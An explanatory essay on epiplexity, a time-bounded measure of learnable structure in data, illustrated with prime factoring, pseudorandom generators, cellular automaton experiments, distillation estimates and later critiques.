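Kolmogorov complexity, the other standard measure, leads to the same puzzle. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program containing the rules of chess, the training algorithm and a random seed would print AlphaZero's weights, so the complexity of those weights is a few pages at most, even though they take up megabytes. Running the program would take thousands of hours on specialised chips, but the definition doesn't count running time. Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption in both theories that the observer has unlimited computation,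 and so could work out perfect play from the rules of chess alone.

### Two primes and their product

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. The number alone determines them, but most people would need a few minutes to find them. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

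Suppose someone who has only the product must guess the last digit of the smaller prime. It has to be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the product's last digit doesn't narrow this down. The answer has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense, because the product determines it. But as far as anyone knows, a person who can't factor the product can do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/4, for a loss of two bits. Once somebody supplies the factors, the loss falls to zero, even though computation alone produced them.

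Xu and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. As Finzi and colleagues describe it, the definition depends on a chosen family of models, such as all those that answer within a certain time. The usable information in a clue is the amount by which it reduces the lowest average loss that any model in the family can achieve. Processing can increase usable information. Over many such products, the product gives a fast model no usable information about the last digit, while the factors give it two bits.

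Finzi and colleagues have two objections to this definition. First, it limits how long a finished model takes to answer but not how long it takes to find the model, so a network that needed a thousand years of training counts the same as one trained overnight. Second, it measures only what remains unpredictable, whereas explaining what AlphaZero's weights contain requires a measure of what a model has learned.

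### Structure and noise

Finzi and colleagues call their measure epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It comes from describing data in two parts. The first is a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second encodes the actual data using those probabilities, which takes fewer bits if the program predicts the data well. A more elaborate program makes the first part longer but may make the second shorter.

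Let P* be the program that makes the expected total as short as possible,

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the data, and only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. Then

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with this time limit can find in the data. Time-bounded entropy is everything that still looks random.

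Suppose three programs can describe a file of a million bits.

| Program | Length in bits | Bits to encode the file | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every possible file as equally likely | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | One second |
| Contains many of the file's patterns | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 | One hour |
| Recalculates the file exactly | 500 | 0 | 500 | A thousand years |

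An observer with one minute sees the file as noise, with an epiplexity of 100 bits. An observer with a day can use the second program, and the epiplexity rises to 20,000 bits. With unlimited time it falls to 500 bits, because a short program accounts for the whole file.

Similarly, a simple chess program that tries every continuation would play perfectly, but only with an enormous amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues contrast this program with AlphaZero's networks, which have millions of parameters and play very well with a moderate amount. The weights store results that the simple program would have to calculate each time. They are useful only because nobody can follow the rules through to the end of every possible game.

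### From 256 random bits to a million

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can reliably tell apart from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that this raises time-bounded entropy by nearly the whole difference in length:

H(output) − H(seed) > n − k − n·ε(k) − c

Here k is the length of the seed, n is the length of the output, and c is a constant. ε(k) is the advantage a fast test can have over guessing, and it becomes negligible as the seed gets longer. A test is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

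With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million bits, Shannon's entropy for the output is still at most 256 bits. For an observer with limited time it is close to a million. (The theorem concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so these figures are only an illustration.)

The proof turns any successful prediction into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from random strings. Suppose a fast model can describe some strings of length n in at least t bits fewer than n. It must give each of them a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and a truly random string of length n is one of them with probability at most 2^−t. If the generator's output were among them noticeably more often, checking for these strings would be such a test. Adding up 2^−t for t from 1 to n gives less than 1, so on average a fast model can save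 no more than about one bit, plus the small allowance n·ε(k).

So deterministic computation can create information for a limited observer if secure generators exist, which modern cryptography assumes but nobody has proved. This information is useless to a student because it is all noise. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output's epiplexity is at most a constant plus n·ε(k).

Their theorem about learnable structure is much weaker. They show that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so the claim that computation can produce megabytes of learnable structure rests on experiments.

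### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that all change at once, following a rule that sets a cell's new colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells. They trained language models on 100 million tokens per rule to predict the final row from the first. The first row determines the final row, so the Shannon entropy of the final row given the first is zero for every rule.

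| Rule | New colour of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's | Low | Low | Soon levels off |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is black | Maximal | Practically none | Doesn't fall |
| 54 | Its own, reversed if either neighbour is black | Medium | High | Keeps falling slowly |

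Rule 15 is trivial because each step only moves the pattern one cell to the right and swaps the colours. After 48 steps the colours have swapped back, so the final row is the first row shifted by 48 cells (if the row wraps around). The models couldn't distinguish Rule 30's output from noise. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide, and a model can learn these gradually.

Each of the three rules can be written on one line, and each used the same amount of computation in the experiment. Only rule 54 produced data with much for the models to learn, so the amount of computation used to produce a dataset is a poor guide to its value.

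A related result helps explain why some transformations add so little information. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the total information can hardly increase, because one can describe the output by undoing the transformation and describing the input instead. Finzi and colleagues suggest avoiding such transformations when making synthetic data. That isn't enough, since the output of Rule 30 is hard to reverse but also hopeless to learn from.

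In a second experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly and others first wrote out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct models did better. Their epiplexity rose with more computation, presumably because they learned more of the moving patterns. Past a certain amount of computation, the models that wrote out the rows suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. These models had probably learned the one-line rule and were applying it.

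Amortisation trades computation at answer time for storage. A student that has to answer at once must store many patterns that a slower teacher can work out from a short rule. The student's weights can therefore end up holding more information than anyone put into the procedure that taught it.

The student may even need skills that the source of its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. A model has to reason from the clues to predict the culprit's name when the detective reveals it, but the author may have chosen the culprit first and invented the clues afterwards. In an experimental version, a program generated random sequences from a table of probabilities, and the models saw only part of the table. They learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence itself, although the program did no estimating. Epiplexity was higher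 than when the models could see the whole table or none of it.

### Adding up the distance between teacher and student

Nobody can search all possible programs for the shortest description, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their more rigorous method uses distillation.

If a sender and a receiver have identical untrained students, the sender could get a trained student to the receiver by transmitting all the training text. But most of the bits sent would encode details that hardly matter, because another text from the same teacher would have trained the student about as well.

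Suppose the teacher gives equal probability to 2¹⁰⁰ passages, and the student gives equal probability to 2¹²⁰, including all of the teacher's. Specifying one particular passage with the student's probabilities takes 120 bits. But a sender and receiver can use shared random numbers to draw the same long list of passages from the student. About one in a million (2²⁰) will also be one of the teacher's. The sender only needs to give the position of the first such passage, which takes a little over 20 bits.

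Twenty bits is also the KL divergence from teacher to student. In practice, the researchers simply calculate this divergence at every training step and add up the results:

description length ≈ Σᵢ KL(teacherᵢ ‖ studentᵢ)

The sum estimates how much structure the student has learned. It leaves out the randomness in the teacher's text, which a plain count of training bits would include. The receiver has to repeat the training to obtain the model, so training time counts towards the limit T, unlike in the definition by Xu and colleagues.

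The teachers were successive versions of a model trained on real data. If a teacher got too far ahead of the student, the researchers froze it until the student caught up, because a large gap would have inflated the sum.

A method that takes less compute needs only an ordinary training run. It adds up, over all the training tokens, how far the loss is above the final loss. If a model's loss on five batches of 1,000 tokens is 5, 3, 2.5, 2.1 and 2 bits per token, the estimate is (3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0) × 1,000 = 4,600 bits. The estimate is near zero for noise, because the loss never falls, and low for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

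This shortcut is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper limit on description length from another, and the difference needn't be an upper limit itself. A program of the estimated length also might not run in the time allowed. The shortcut typically gives figures several times larger than the distillation method does, although the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order. Even the distillation method can miss the true value, since the researchers tried only certain networks and training settings. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the numbers of bits.

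Later work has focused on making the estimates more practical. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method naturally provides a low-compute signal for each batch that training could optimise directly. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proposes two new estimates that use the current loss instead of the final one, so they can guide the choice of data during training.

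*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) notes a different limitation. Epiplexity describes how much structure is available in principle, regardless of how the learning takes place, so a particular student may not find that structure. The image classifiers in earlier sections often failed to copy teachers with the same design as themselves, even though a perfect copy was possible.

### Learnable but useless

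A student can also learn a lot of structure that doesn't help with the task its developer cares about, just as someone can memorise a railway timetable, which is highly structured, without getting better at algebra.

Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on any given task, but they have some evidence of a connection. They trained models on records of chess games, writing either the moves first and then the final position, or the position first and then the moves. The final position follows easily from the moves, but working out the moves from the position is much harder. Putting the position first led to higher epiplexity at large compute budgets. After further training, models that had learned from this order were clearly better than the others at judging which side had the advantage, but only equally good at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

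*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) constructs a case where the connection fails. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, data differ systematically from the training data.) It uses two artificial datasets of 64-token sequences, in which only the last six tokens can contain the pattern needed for the final test. Dataset A had a rich, repetitive background, but the pattern appeared in only about 10% of its sequences. Dataset B had a simpler background, and the pattern appeared in 95%. A scored higher than B in all three training runs on a measure meant to reflect the total structure learned, but the model trained on B was more accurate in two of the three when tested on new data with an altered background.

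The experiment is small, and its score is a poor stand-in for epiplexity. The score depends almost entirely on the model's lowest loss on held-out data, which is closer to a measure of the randomness that remains. Two datasets can have the same final loss even if the model had to learn far more from one of them. But Li's general argument holds without this score, because no single number calculated without regard to the task can rank datasets correctly for every task.

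### Consequences and unobserved facts

Computation can reveal what follows from the rules and data a system already has, but not facts that those rules and data leave undetermined.

One of the cellular automaton experiments shows both limits. Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells and hid some cells of the first row from the model. With three hidden cells, there are eight possible first rows. A model with enough computation could work out the consequences of all eight and rule out more of them as it saw each cell of the final row, but its total loss would still be three bits. In the experiments, the loss fell to one bit per hidden cell and stopped there, and the computation needed to reach that point grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

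Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, similarly distinguish how much information a system's internal state carries about its environment (Shannon mutual information) from the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. The data processing inequality still limits the mutual information.

Search in Go differs greatly from a language model's self-distillation because the rules of Go determine everything about the game. The new positions that AlphaGo Zero's search calculates are therefore as good as newly collected data. A language model that trains on its own drafts only learns to produce more quickly what it could already write, which can be valuable but adds no facts about the world.

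MuZero is an intermediate case because it searches with rules it has learned. If it has learned a rule wrongly, its search explores a slightly different game, and correcting the mistake takes real games rather than more searching.

Extra computation can answer questions in mathematics, as it can in Go, because theorems follow from axioms. It can also reveal how a computer program behaves, since anyone can find that out by running the program. In medicine, however, it can't show whether a new drug shrinks tumours if the model's data leave the question open. It might still identify the trial that would settle the most open questions, but someone would have to run that trial to get the answers.

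If one document names Anna as Ben's mother and another names Ben as Carla's father, a model can infer that Anna is Carla's grandmother, even if no document says so, but it can't infer Carla's birthday from these documents. Many cases combine computation with new data. For example, when a speech recogniser transcribes new recordings and then trains its successor on the transcripts, it produces the transcripts by computation, but the recordings are new data.

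If everything in the world follows from the laws of physics, a short program could in principle reproduce all human writing, but Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation would probably be out of reach for any observer that could physically exist. The program would also need the world's initial state as input, which somebody would have to observe.

### Is anything gained, or only made accessible?

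Finzi and colleagues describe computation as creating new information. A critic could object that a number already determines its prime factors, for example, so factoring it only makes them accessible.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) offers some support for this view with the example of a simulator that generates market crises. A model that sees only the simulated prices may have to learn how falling prices force investors to sell, which drives prices down further. If the model also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse, because the code already explains them. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero might seem to have had nothing left to learn, because it had the rules of chess from the start.

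Having a system's code helps only an observer with enough time to run it. Simulating a few months of a market might take seconds, but following the rules of chess through every possible game would take far too long. A player with limited time who knows the rules therefore still has almost everything to learn about good play.

The objection is right that the word "create" can mislead. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer has to store to predict well within a time limit, and an observer with more time may need to store less. In the example of the three programs, giving the observer more time reduced the file's epiplexity from 20,000 bits to 500, which would make no sense if epiplexity counted the facts that an observer had discovered.

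The disagreement is then mostly about words. Both sides can accept that the product determines its factors, and that nobody could use the factors until someone found them. Whether a teacher has already done the computation makes a great practical difference for a student that has to answer in a single pass.
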